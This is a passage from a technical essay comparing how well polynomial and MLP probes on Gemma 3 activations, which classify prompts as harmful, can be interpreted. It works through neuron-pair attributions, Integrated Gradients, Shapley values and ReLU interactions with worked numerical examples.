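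The probe can also run as a cascade. It computes the linear score and stops if the probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds the degree-2 term and checks again, continuing up to degree 5 only if the prompt remains ambiguous. With cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.9, the probe stops immediately on a prompt with a linear probability of 0.95, and the complete explanation is a list of 5,376 linear shares. Borderline decisions, which customers and auditors would presumably ask about most, therefore have the most complicated explanations.

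### The share of one pair

To find what a pair of neurons contributes at degree 2, write out the square in each component:

$$\lambda_r (z \cdot u_r)^2 = \lambda_r \sum_i \sum_j u_{ir}\,u_{jr}\,z_i z_j$$

For two different neurons, the product $z_iz_j$ appears twice, once in each order. Adding up the components gives the formula that Oldfield and colleagues use:

$$c_{ij} = 2\left(\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{ir}\, u_{jr}\right) z_i z_j$$

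The product of neuron $i$ with itself appears only once, so its share has no factor of 2: $c_{ii} = \left(\sum_r \lambda_r u_{ir}^2\right) z_i^2$. This share can be attributed to neuron $i$ alone.

An invented case with three neurons and rank 2 is small enough to check by hand. Take the activations from the earlier examples (2, −1 and 0.5) and the same linear part, which gives 1.5 with its constant. Let the two components be

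- $u_1 = (1, 1, 2)$ with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$
- $u_2 = (1, 0, -2)$ with $\lambda_2 = -0.2$

The probe computes $z \cdot u_1 = 2 - 1 + 1 = 2$ and $z \cdot u_2 = 2 + 0 - 1 = 1$. The components therefore contribute $0.5 \times 4 = 2.0$ and $-0.2 \times 1 = -0.2$, which makes the degree-2 part 1.8 and the logit 3.3. The formula for $c_{ij}$ divides the same 1.8 by neurons:

| Neurons | Calculation | Share of the logit |
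|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | (0.5 − 0.2) × 4 | 1.2 |
| 2 with itself | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 with itself | (2.0 − 0.8) × 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 × 0.5 × (−2) | −2.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 × (1.0 + 0.4) × 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 × 1.0 × (−0.5) | −1.0 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The second component lowers the logit by 0.2 overall but adds 0.8 to the joint share of neurons 1 and 3, because their weights in $u_2$ have opposite signs and $\lambda_2$ is negative. This is another reason to examine pairs of neurons rather than components.

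The shares also give the exact effect of ablating neurons. The terms that include neuron 1 are its linear share of 3.0 and the degree-2 shares of 1.2, −2.0 and 2.8, which add up to 5.0. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the linear part to −1.5 and changes $z \cdot u_1$ to 0 and $z \cdot u_2$ to −1. The logit therefore falls from 3.3 to −1.7, a drop of 5.0 that matches the sum of the shares.

Someone who wants one number per neuron can split each pair's share in half, and the compressed form makes this very cheap. Neuron $i$'s part of the degree-2 score is

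$$z_i \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{ir}\,(z \cdot u_r)$$

In the example, this gives 1.6, −1.0 and 1.2, which again add up to 1.8. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give this equal split at degree 2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the two methods agree on a function exactly when it is a sum of terms that are each either a product of different variables or a function of a single variable.

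### One prompt on Gemma 3

Oldfield and colleagues demonstrate the pair formula on one prompt that asks how to make a nuclear bomb. They average the activations at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B and score them using the trained probe's terms up to degree 2. The logit is 18.11, so the estimated probability of harm differs from 1 by about one part in 70 million.

Some of the largest pairwise contributions involve neuron 4830. It adds about 0.005 to the logit together with neuron 2483, and another 0.005 together with neuron 4916. Together with neuron 1960, it subtracts 0.002.

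A leading pair accounts for about 0.03% of the logit, so removing it would lower the score only from 18.11 to roughly 18.105. It would take about 3,600 pairs of that size to reach 18.11, and there are 14,448,000 pairs of different neurons. Oldfield and colleagues plot the 28 pairs among eight neurons. The positive and negative values largely cancel, leaving a total of around 0.01.

The paper gives the total logit but not how it divides between the linear part and the products, and how to interpret the demonstration depends heavily on that division. If the pairs add up to several logits, thousands of them must be involved, and no short list can account for the decision. If they add up to very little, the decision was nearly linear, and the shares of a plain linear probe would have explained it almost as well. The second possibility is quite plausible for such a blatant request. An ambiguous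 prompt that the linear probe got wrong and the degree-2 probe got right would have been a better test of what pair shares can explain.

A fuller account wouldn't have been hard to produce, since calculating every pair's share takes about 64 multiplications and additions per pair. That is under a billion in all, which a graphics processor does in well under a second. Plotting how much of the degree-2 part the top 100, 10,000 or million pairs account for would then show whether the probe's interactions are concentrated in a few pairs or spread over millions.

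Oldfield and colleagues concede that the attributions are dense, which suggests that the score is spread over many combinations of neurons. A list of these combinations is too long to read, and its entries mean nothing to a reader, since nobody knows what neuron 4830, for example, represents. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that sparser probes, or probes on more interpretable features than raw neurons, might help.

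Both problems were smaller in the study of human readers by Dubey and colleagues, so its evidence that polynomials are interpretable may not fully carry over to probes. The inputs were named attributes of birds, such as beak shape, and each explanation contained only the seven most important terms, of which about three on average were pairs. Participants saw explanations for a few birds from two species, then had to guess from new explanations alone which species the model had predicted. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 71% of the time with the polynomial's explanations, 67% with a linear model's, and 65% with those from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear approximation around one prediction of a neural network.

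So the advantage was modest, even with readable features. Accuracy also fell when the explanations had more than seven terms. Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairs offer the best compromise between performance and interpretability. With a penalty on the weights, their bird classifier reached competitive accuracy using about 6% of the possible pairs. If the same fraction worked on Gemma 3, that would still leave hundreds of thousands of pairs.

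### Beyond pairs

The same derivation works at higher degrees. Three different neurons have six orderings, so their joint share at degree 3 is

$$c_{ijk} = 6\left(\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{ir}\, u_{jr}\, u_{kr}\right) z_i z_j z_k$$

with the vectors and coefficients that the probe learned for degree 3. For five neurons at degree 5, the multiplier is 120. Each calculation involves 64 short products, so an operator can ask about any particular set of neurons and get an exact answer almost instantly.

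Computing the share of every combination becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. Gemma 3 has about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ triples of neurons and 3.7 × 10¹⁶ sets of five. At a billion sets per second, a computer would take about 14 milliseconds to process all the pairs for one prompt and 26 seconds for the triples, but over a year for the sets of five. Storing the results for the sets of five at four bytes each would take around 150 million gigabytes. Researchers can use the formula to compute the share of any set they choose, but they need another way to decide which sets to check.

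Higher degrees also change the shares of pairs. At degree 3, the probe has terms such as $z_1^2z_2$ and $z_1z_2^2$, which involve only two neurons. Degree 4 adds three more such terms for every pair, and degree 5 adds another four. In the full probe, the interaction between two neurons is therefore the sum of ten terms, and $c_{ij}$ is only one of them. A pair that raises the score at degree 2 could lower it once the other nine terms are added.

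The Gemma demonstration therefore explains the probe truncated at degree 2, and its pair shares don't explain the degree-5 score. Oldfield and colleagues compare the degree-5 version with MLP probes in their main table of accuracy results. An operator can have a complete list of pair shares for the truncated probe or the full polynomial's score, but those shares won't add up to the full score.

Some summaries do survive at degree 5. The total contribution of each degree is available at no extra cost, because the probe computes it anyway. Integrated Gradients also has a closed form for a TPC when the baseline is zero. Neuron $i$'s share of the degree-$k$ part is

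$$z_i \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{ir}\,(z \cdot u_r)^{k-1}$$

which follows from averaging the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. Adding this up over the five degrees gives 5,376 numbers that account for the whole difference between the score and the constant $w_0$. They no longer show which neurons acted together, so they give up the very thing that the polynomial was meant to provide. But they are exact, quick to compute, and about as long as the list for a linear probe.

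### An argument from the formula

Oldfield and colleagues contrast polynomial probes with MLP probes on the basis of their form. They train many MLP probes as accuracy baselines but don't run an attribution method on any of them, so they don't measure how badly such methods do.

They also do not test the TPC's own attributions by ablation. This omission matters less if the baseline is zero in the coordinates that the probe uses, because the agreement between its shares and the effect of an ablation then follows from algebra, as in the example with three neurons. A test could only reveal a bug in the code. A more informative experiment would remove the leading pairs from the score and count how many must be removed before the verdict changes.

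The polynomial and MLP probes have similar structures. On Gemma 3, the degree-5 TPC computes 64 weighted sums of the neurons at each of four degrees, 256 in total, and raises them to powers. The MLP probe of matching size has 1,382,147 parameters, which corresponds to 257 hidden units, and each unit also starts from a weighted sum of all the neurons. Both probes then multiply each result by a coefficient and add them up. The extra difficulty of attributing the MLP probe's decisions must therefore come from using ReLU in place of powers, because a power expands into a fixed list of products and ReLU doesn't.

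## Why interactions inside an MLP probe are hard to trace

Oldfield and colleagues write "unlike with MLP-based probes" but don't explain why MLP probes differ. Their argument is presumably that an operator can't read anything about combinations of neurons from an MLP probe's weights, because tracing a decision through the weights requires a fixed coefficient for each combination, and a ReLU network has no finite list of such coefficients.

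The second premise is true, apart from special cases. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots, but ReLU is zero for every negative input. ReLU therefore isn't a polynomial, and a hidden unit's output can't be written as a finite sum of products of neuron activations. The special cases arise when the nonlinear parts of hidden units cancel. For example, $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$, so two hidden units can together compute a linear function.

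The first premise holds for only one way of tracing, and the conclusion is too strong. An MLP probe's weights are as fixed as a polynomial's, and on any single prompt they reduce to a list of weights like a linear probe's.

### Gates and linear regions

Hidden unit $k$ takes the weighted sum $w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $b_k$ is a constant called its bias. Its gate $g_k$ is 1 (open) if the sum is positive and 0 (closed) otherwise. With output weights $v_k$ and an output bias $c$, the logit is

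$$s = c + \sum_k v_k\, g_k\,(w_k \cdot z + b_k)$$

While no gate changes, every $g_k$ is a constant, and collecting the terms for each neuron gives

$$s = \Big(c + \sum_k v_k g_k b_k\Big) + \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \sum_k v_k g_k w_{ki}$$

For a fixed pattern of gates, the MLP probe is a linear probe with weights $a_i$. The activation vectors that open the same gates form a *linear region*, and the probe has different weights in each region. An operator who knows which gates a prompt opens can compute the weights for that prompt in a fraction of a second.

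The MLP probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 has 257 hidden units. Each has 5,376 input weights, a bias and an output weight, and the output has one more bias, which gives $257 \times 5{,}378 + 1 = 1{,}382{,}147$ parameters. (The formula in the paper omits the biases for brevity.)

With 257 gates there are $2^{257}$ possible patterns, about $2 \times 10^{77}$. Each pattern almost certainly has an activation vector that produces it. There are far more neurons than hidden units, so unless the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly dependent, the neurons can give the 257 sums any values. Real prompts produce very few of these patterns, since the 87,000 training examples can produce at most 87,000. If most prompts produced only a handful of patterns, a handful of weight lists would describe the probe quite well. Oldfield and colleagues don't report how many patterns their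 prompts produce.

Neurons interact through the gates. Each gate depends on a sum over all the neurons, so changing neuron 2 can open or close a gate and change the weight on neuron 1. For a rough estimate of how often this happens, suppose that the 5,376 terms in each hidden unit's sum are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and that the biases are zero. Setting one neuron to zero then changes about one of the 257 gates on average, while setting a random half of the neurons to zero changes about 64. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the contrast probably holds. An MLP probe can therefore look almost linear when neurons are ablated one at a time and still be far from linear over the whole distance from the baseline to the prompt.

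### One hidden unit with two neurons

The smallest useful example is a probe with a single hidden unit, $f(z) = \text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$. Its score is 2 at the activations (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline, where both activations are zero. The four standard ways of dividing the score of 2 between the two neurons give three different answers.

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
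| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The ReLU is active at (2, 1), so both slopes are 1 and gradient times input equals the activations, 2 and 1. Ablation happens to give the same values. Removing neuron 1 lowers the score by 2, to $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$, and removing neuron 2 lowers it by 1, to $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$.

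Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, along which the activations are $(2t, t)$. The hidden unit's sum is $3t - 1$, so the unit is off for the first third of the line, and each neuron gets credit only for the remaining two thirds. The Shapley value averages each neuron's contribution over the two orders in which the neurons can be switched on. Neuron 1 adds 1 if it is switched on first and 2 if second, while neuron 2 adds 0 if first and 1 if second.

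The interaction between the two neurons is $f(2,1) - f(2,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 2 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 1$. When the activations change, this interaction changes very differently from the interaction in a product.

| Activations | Interaction in $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ | Interaction in $z_1 z_2$ | ReLU interaction divided by $z_1 z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
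| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (10, 10) | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the coefficient an operator would infer for the pair from one prompt. This coefficient is always 1 for the product but varies by prompt for the ReLU unit, so an operator who knows the pair's share on one prompt can't predict it on the next without evaluating the probe again.

### A second derivative of zero

A standard test for interaction in a smooth function is the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope with respect to neuron 1 changes as neuron 2 changes. For $w_{12}z_1z_2$, it equals $w_{12}$, the coefficient an operator wants.

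For the ReLU unit, the slope with respect to neuron 1 is 0 when the gate is closed and 1 when it is open, so the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $z_1 + z_2 = 1$, where it doesn't exist. The test therefore detects no interaction at (2, 1), although removing the neurons shows an interaction of 1.

The mismatch arises because the mixed second derivatives of the two functions are distributed differently. The interaction is the integral of this derivative over the rectangle whose opposite corners are the baseline and the input. For the product, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is the rectangle's area. The ReLU unit bends only along one line, so its interaction depends on how much of that line lies inside the rectangle, measured along either axis. At (0.8, 0.7), the line crosses the rectangle from $z_1 = 0.3$ to $z_1 = 0.8$, and the interaction is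 0.5. At (1, 1), the line runs from corner to corner, and the interaction is 1. A larger rectangle contains no more of the line, so the interaction stays at 1.

Janizek and colleagues point out that earlier methods based on second derivatives fail to detect any interaction in ReLU networks for this reason. After training, they replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ increases. With $\beta = 10$, the smoothed unit has an interaction of about 0.93 at (2, 1) instead of 1. A larger $\beta$ brings this value closer to 1 but makes the bend sharper, and in the bound they prove for a one-layer network, the number of sample points their method needs grows with $\beta^2$. Smoothing makes the interaction detectable with second derivatives, but there is still no fixed coefficient for it because the smoothed unit's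 second derivative changes from one input to the next.

### Interactions of every size

A single hidden unit in an MLP probe can have an interaction among as many neurons as it has nonzero weights, whereas an interaction in a degree-5 polynomial can involve at most five neurons.

If the score is $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 + z_3 - 1)$ and all three neurons are at 1, the score is 2. With only one neuron at 1 and the others at 0, the score is 0, and with two at 1 it is 1. Each of the three pairs therefore has an interaction of $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. These pair interactions add up to 3, which is 1 more than the score, so the interaction among all three neurons is negative: $2 - (1 + 1 + 1) + (0 + 0 + 0) - 0 = -1$.

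If $n$ neurons all have an activation of 1 and the hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + \dots + z_n - 1)$, every set of two or more neurons has an interaction of +1 if its size is even and −1 if its size is odd. With 20 neurons, this hidden unit has only 20 input weights and a bias, but it produces 1,048,555 nonzero interactions, all of the same magnitude, which add up to a score of 19.

This example shows how unhelpful a complete list of interactions can be. The hidden unit's function is easy to understand, since it only adds the activations, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. The million interactions correctly describe the same score, but none of them is small enough to leave out. They are hard to read because the function is poorly suited to being described as separate combinations.

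A hidden unit produces no interactions if its gate never changes as neurons switch between the baseline and their activations. For instance, $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 + 1)$ is linear when both activations are positive. But a hidden unit in a real probe adds thousands of positive and negative terms. Its gate would usually be open with only the positive terms and closed with only the negative ones, unless the bias outweighed them. So nearly every hidden unit probably produces interactions.

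### What the weights do reveal

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) show in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* that an MLP's weights carry some information about its interactions. They prove that features can interact only if they all feed into at least one common hidden unit, so a zero weight rules out many interactions at once. But in a typical trained network, almost no weight is exactly zero, and a hidden unit with $n$ nonzero weights allows up to $2^n$ interactions.

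Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, ranks these candidates. For a network with one hidden layer, the strength of a set of features at a hidden unit is the size of the unit's output weight multiplied by an average of the sizes of the unit's input weights for those features. They rule out the arithmetic mean because, unlike the minimum, it can give a positive strength to a set that includes a feature with zero weight.

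To avoid checking every set of features, the method sorts each hidden unit's input weights by size and considers only the features with the two largest weights, the three largest, and so on. For the Gemma MLP probe, this would give at most $257 \times 5{,}375$ candidates, or about 1.4 million, instead of $2^{5376}$. Tsang and colleagues also add a penalty during training that pushes unimportant weights towards zero. They report that the method detects interactions either about as well as the best existing methods or significantly better, depending on the type.

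So an operator can use the weights to rank likely interactions, but this ranking is much less informative than an attribution. The interaction strengths describe the whole network rather than one prompt, have no sign, and don't add up to the logit.

They can also be wrong about a particular probe. The formula for the strength doesn't include the bias, so $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 + 100)$ get the same strength for their two neurons, although the second is linear unless the activations are extremely negative. Cancellation causes a similar error. The function $z_1 + z_2$ has no interaction, but a network could compute it as $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2) - \text{ReLU}(-z_1 - z_2)$. Each hidden unit then gives the pair a strength of 1 (using the minimum), and the method adds these to get 2.

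### When the shares add up exactly

The best case for MLP probes comes from networks without biases. If every bias is zero, doubling all the activations doubles every hidden unit's sum and leaves every gate as it was. The score doubles too. More generally, no gate changes anywhere on the straight line from zero to the prompt, so the slopes at the prompt hold for the whole journey. This means that

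$$f(z) = \sum_i a_i z_i$$

with no remainder. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this for bias-free ReLU networks of any depth. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, add that gradient times input is then identical to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, so it inherits all the properties that made Integrated Gradients attractive, including completeness. It also needs only one gradient calculation, where Integrated Gradients usually needs between 20 and 300. In the two application areas they tested, removing the biases had little effect on accuracy.

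A bias-free MLP probe would give an operator 5,376 shares that add up exactly to the logit, with almost no extra computation. This is a serious objection to a simple contrast between transparent polynomials and opaque MLPs, because a polynomial's shares can fail to add up to its score. For $z_1z_2$ at (2, 1), gradient times input gives shares that total 4, although the score is only 2, because each neuron gets credit for the whole product. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a "half rule" to correct the same double counting in language models whose layers multiply two signals together. In a polynomial probe, the shares from the degree-$k$ part must be divided by $k$.

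Completeness is only one of the criteria. Consider $\text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$ at (3, 1), where the score is 2. Gradient times input gives neuron 1 a share of 3 and neuron 2 a share of −1, which add up to the score. Removing neuron 1 changes the hidden unit's sum from 2 to −1, but ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so the score falls by only 2. An operator who relied on the share of 3 would overestimate neuron 1's effect.

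The error comes from the interaction between the two neurons. Neuron 1 alone scores 3 and neuron 2 alone scores 0, so the remaining −1 belongs to the pair. Neuron 2 can lower the score only when neuron 1 has raised it. Gradient times input assigns the whole −1 to neuron 2, which hides neuron 1's part in it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a similar but more extreme example, the minimum of two activations. A bias-free ReLU network can compute it because $\min(z_1, z_2) = z_1 - \text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$. At (1, 3) the score is 1, but setting either activation to 0 makes the score 0, so the whole score is an interaction. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both assign all of it to neuron 1, while the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each neuron. The paper calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

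Single-neuron shares can't match the effect of every ablation in a polynomial probe or an MLP probe, which follows from a result that Ancona and colleagues proved. But a polynomial probe also has a term for each combination of neurons, and an operator can use these terms to work out the effect of any ablation. A bias-free MLP probe gives exact single-neuron shares, as a linear probe does, but it has no terms for combinations.

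### What the biases add

Most MLP probes have biases, including the one with 257 hidden units. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the score then has a second part:

$$f(z) = \sum_i a_i z_i + \Big(c + \sum_k v_k g_k b_k\Big)$$

For $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1), the neurons' shares add up to 3 and the bias contributes −1. Biases can also account for the entire score. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - z)$ at $z = 2$, the score is 1 but the slope is zero, so the neuron's share is zero.

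Leaving the biases out of a probe might not remove this remainder completely. Oldfield and colleagues rescale the activations before training. If the rescaling subtracts each neuron's mean, a bias-free probe has no remainder relative to the mean activation vector, but it generally has one relative to an all-zero vector of original activations.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to report the bias terms as well as the slopes. This works well for image classifiers because a hidden unit in a convolutional network depends on only a small patch of the image, so they can display its bias term at that location. A hidden unit in an MLP probe takes input from all 5,376 neurons, so there is no natural way to assign its bias term to particular neurons.

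Integrated Gradients deals with the remainder differently, by averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. In a probe with one hidden layer, each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate along this line, so each gate switches at most once. The line therefore crosses at most 258 of the $2^{257}$ linear regions. Because slopes are constant within each region, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes Integrated Gradients exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

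However, the shares no longer follow one rule within a region. In the earlier example, each neuron's share is 2/3 of its activation at (2, 1) but 29/30 at (20, 10), although the same gate is open and the slopes are still 1. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this is unavoidable in general, because no list of one number per feature can both account for the score and depend only on the weights of the current region.

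They regard such behaviour as counterintuitive, and illustrate it with a function that is $z_1 + 3z_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3z_1 + z_2$ when both are above 1. Integrated Gradients gives shares of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4), so the ranking reverses within one region. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because a ReLU network could compute both pieces as $z_1 + 3z_2 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1 - 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_2 - 1)$, in which the inputs don't interact. Removing the first input at (4, 4) lowers this score by 10, and removing the second lowers it by 6. The shares therefore measure the inputs' contributions correctly, and they differ from the slopes because slopes measure the effect of small changes. MLP probes are hard to trace because one neuron's gate usually depends on the others, which it doesn't in this example.

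### The same difficulty inside language models

Interpretability researchers encountered this problem earlier in the MLP layers of language models, which have the same basic structure as an MLP probe. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) says that nonlinear activation functions introduce complicated interactions between input features, "typically of all orders". The example with 20 neurons shows that this can be literally true. The paper adds that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so researchers can't freely replace the hidden units with more meaningful combinations of them. For these reasons, researchers have often treated an MLP layer as a single, indivisible component.

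In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue that "element-wise nonlinearities" make it difficult to trace computations through an MLP layer. These are functions, such as ReLU, that a network applies to each hidden unit's sum separately. The researchers also criticise the usual alternatives. Gradient-based methods approximate the layer as linear near particular inputs, so they may miss part of the nonlinear computation and may do poorly on inputs unlike those studied. The bias-free example $\text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$ shows both problems, because the slopes are exact at (3, 1) but don't correctly predict the output when neuron 1 is removed.

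Oldfield and colleagues cite this longer paper when they call their own probe's architecture inherently interpretable, so it is the closest thing to a source for their remark about MLP probes. It explains why MLPs are hard to interpret more than it measures how hard they are. Pearce and colleagues study layers that multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a nonlinearity to one, and they find interpretable structure in those layers. They suggest that a similar mechanism would be harder to find in a conventional MLP, but they don't try to find one.

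An MLP probe is easier to trace than a layer in the middle of a language model, because it has one output and no later layers transform the result. For any prompt, an operator can see which of the probe's 257 hidden units raised the logit, but not which of the language model's neurons did.

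## What attribution methods can recover from a trained MLP probe, and at what cost

Besides reading the weights, an analyst can find out which neurons mattered to an MLP probe by running the trained probe on altered activation vectors and seeing how the logit changes. The probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 needs only about 1.4 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per run, so trying millions of alterations for a single prompt is practical.

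### Ablating neurons in pairs

Ablating each neuron in turn takes 5,376 runs, and ablating every pair takes 14,448,000. The pairwise runs need about $2 \times 10^{13}$ multiply-adds, which would take a modern GPU about a second.

Most of that arithmetic is avoidable. Ablating neuron $i$ lowers the sum in hidden unit $k$ by exactly $w_{ki}z_i$, so an analyst can store these products once and then adjust only the 257 sums for each pair. This reduces the total to about 4 billion multiply-adds. Computing pair shares with the truncated polynomial classifier's formula takes about 0.9 billion, because the classifier has 64 components instead of 257 hidden units. The MLP probe therefore requires about four times as much computation for pairs as the polynomial, but the amount is negligible for both.

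The MLP probe's pair interactions are harder to interpret, though, because they can depend on whether the analyst starts from the baseline and switches neurons on or starts from the prompt and switches them off. In a degree-2 polynomial, both methods give the same interaction. Take the earlier hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + \dots + z_{20} - 1)$ with all 20 activations at 1. Starting from the baseline, the unit outputs 0 with either neuron on and 1 with both on, so their interaction is 1. Starting from the prompt, the output falls from 19 to 18 without one neuron and to 17 without both, so their interaction is $19 - 18 - 18 + 17 = 0$, and an analyst who only ablated pairs from the prompt would conclude that the unit was linear.

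Interactions measured from the baseline do reveal the nonlinearity, but they leave out everything that larger sets contribute. In this example, adding more of them makes the account worse for a long time before it gets better:

| Interactions included | Total | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0 | 19 |
| Single neurons and pairs | 190 | 19 |
| Up to sets of three | −950 | 19 |
| Up to sets of four | 3,895 | 19 |
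| All sets | 19 | 19 |

Single neurons and pairs may account for most of a trained probe's decision. An analyst can easily check this by adding up their interactions and comparing the total with the change in the logit. If the two nearly match, the list of pairs is a reasonable account of the decision. If they don't, the analyst could go on to the 26 billion sets of three, which would take a graphics processor seconds to minutes, but the gap might not shrink. For a degree-5 polynomial, the gap must close once sets of five are included, whereas for an MLP probe it may not close until the analyst has included sets of thousands of neurons.

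### Shapley values from random orderings

The Shapley value avoids these huge cancelling terms by giving each neuron one number. In the same example, each of the 20 neurons gets a share of 0.95, and the shares add up to 19. These shares describe the hidden unit much more sensibly than the 190 pairs do.

The exact formula averages over $2^{5375}$ subsets for each neuron, so analysts usually estimate that average from a random sample of the orders in which the neurons can be switched on. Each order takes $n + 1$ runs for $n$ items, as *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) notes for the similar task of dividing credit among training examples.

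That would be 5,377 runs per ordering on Gemma 3, but a probe with one hidden layer allows the same shortcut as before. Switching on a neuron adds one stored product to each of the 257 sums. An ordering therefore takes about 2.8 million multiply-adds, the same as two ordinary runs, and a thousand orderings take less computation than the full set of pair interactions.

Sampling orderings introduces error. If a neuron's contribution varies between orderings with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate from $m$ orderings has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many orderings. In the example with 20 neurons, a neuron adds 0 if it comes first and 1 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.22. The standard error is about 0.022 after 100 orderings and 0.0022 after 10,000.

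The analyst can also bound the error from the weights alone. Switching on neuron $i$ changes hidden unit $k$'s contribution to the logit by an amount between 0 and $v_k w_{ki} z_i$. The total change therefore falls within a range of width $A_i = \sum_k |v_k w_{ki} z_i|$, and the standard error is at most $A_i/(2\sqrt{m})$. With 10,000 orderings, this bound is 0.5% of $A_i$. The bound is less reassuring if the hidden units' contributions largely cancel, because $A_i$ may then be far larger than the neuron's share.

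Checking completeness cannot reveal this error. Every ordering starts at the baseline and ends at the prompt, so the estimated shares add up to the correct total even if each one is badly wrong. Repeating the estimate with new orderings is a better test.

One refinement is to use each ordering together with its reverse. When an interaction involves only two neurons, each comes second in exactly one of the two orderings, so averaging the orderings splits the interaction's contribution equally between them. One ordering and its reverse therefore give the exact Shapley values of any degree-2 polynomial. The refinement helps much less with interactions among three or more neurons. In the 20-neuron example, 50 such pairs of orderings give a standard error of 0.021, compared with 0.022 for 100 unpaired orderings.

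*Shapley Values* (2025) compares this approach with a paired version of KernelSHAP, which estimates the shares by fitting a weighted regression to the scores of random subsets. In an example with ten features, the orderings gave clearly smaller errors for the same number of samples. But each sample took 20 runs of the model instead of two, and KernelSHAP had smaller errors for the same number of runs. For an MLP probe with one hidden layer, the orderings probably give smaller errors for the same compute, since successive runs differ by a single neuron and require almost no calculation.

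Analysts can also fit a stand-in model whose Shapley values are easy to compute. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) does this with a compressed polynomial-like model and reports speedups of 25 to 1,000 times over a version of KernelSHAP that estimates interactions. If the stand-in's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the original model's for every subset of features, the single-feature shares are off by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the error bound doubles with each feature added to an interaction. The leading pair in the Gemma demonstration contributed about 0.005 to the polynomial's logit. To guarantee an error below 0.005 for a pair of the same size in an MLP probe, the stand-in would have to match the probe to within about 0.001 on all $2^{5376}$ subsets, which no one could verify by testing.

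### A pair formula from Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, gives shares to pairs without leaving a remainder. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, which gives the part of neuron $i$'s share that is due to neuron $j$. For two different neurons and a baseline of zero, this part is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = z_i z_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f(\alpha\beta z)}{\partial z_i \partial z_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

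Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positions along the line from the baseline to the prompt. Neuron $i$'s own effect, $\Gamma_{ii}$, is its Integrated Gradients share minus the sum of its shares with all the other neurons, so all the $\Gamma$ values add up to the change in the logit.

A ReLU network must first be smoothed with SoftPlus, and the method can take a lot of compute because the bound on the number of sample points grows with both the number of features and the sharpness of the SoftPlus. Janizek and colleagues still found it practical where other methods weren't. For a five-layer network with 500 inputs, they estimated that computing a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index for all pairs of inputs would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples.

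For a probe with one hidden layer, neither smoothing nor sampling is necessary, because the integral has an exact solution. Let $t_k$ be the fraction of the way from the baseline to the prompt at which hidden unit $k$'s gate switches. Adding $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$ gives the pair's share:

$$2\left(\sum_k v_k h_k\, w_{ki} w_{kj}\right) z_i z_j, \qquad h_k = \frac{t_k \ln(1/t_k)}{|w_k \cdot z|}$$

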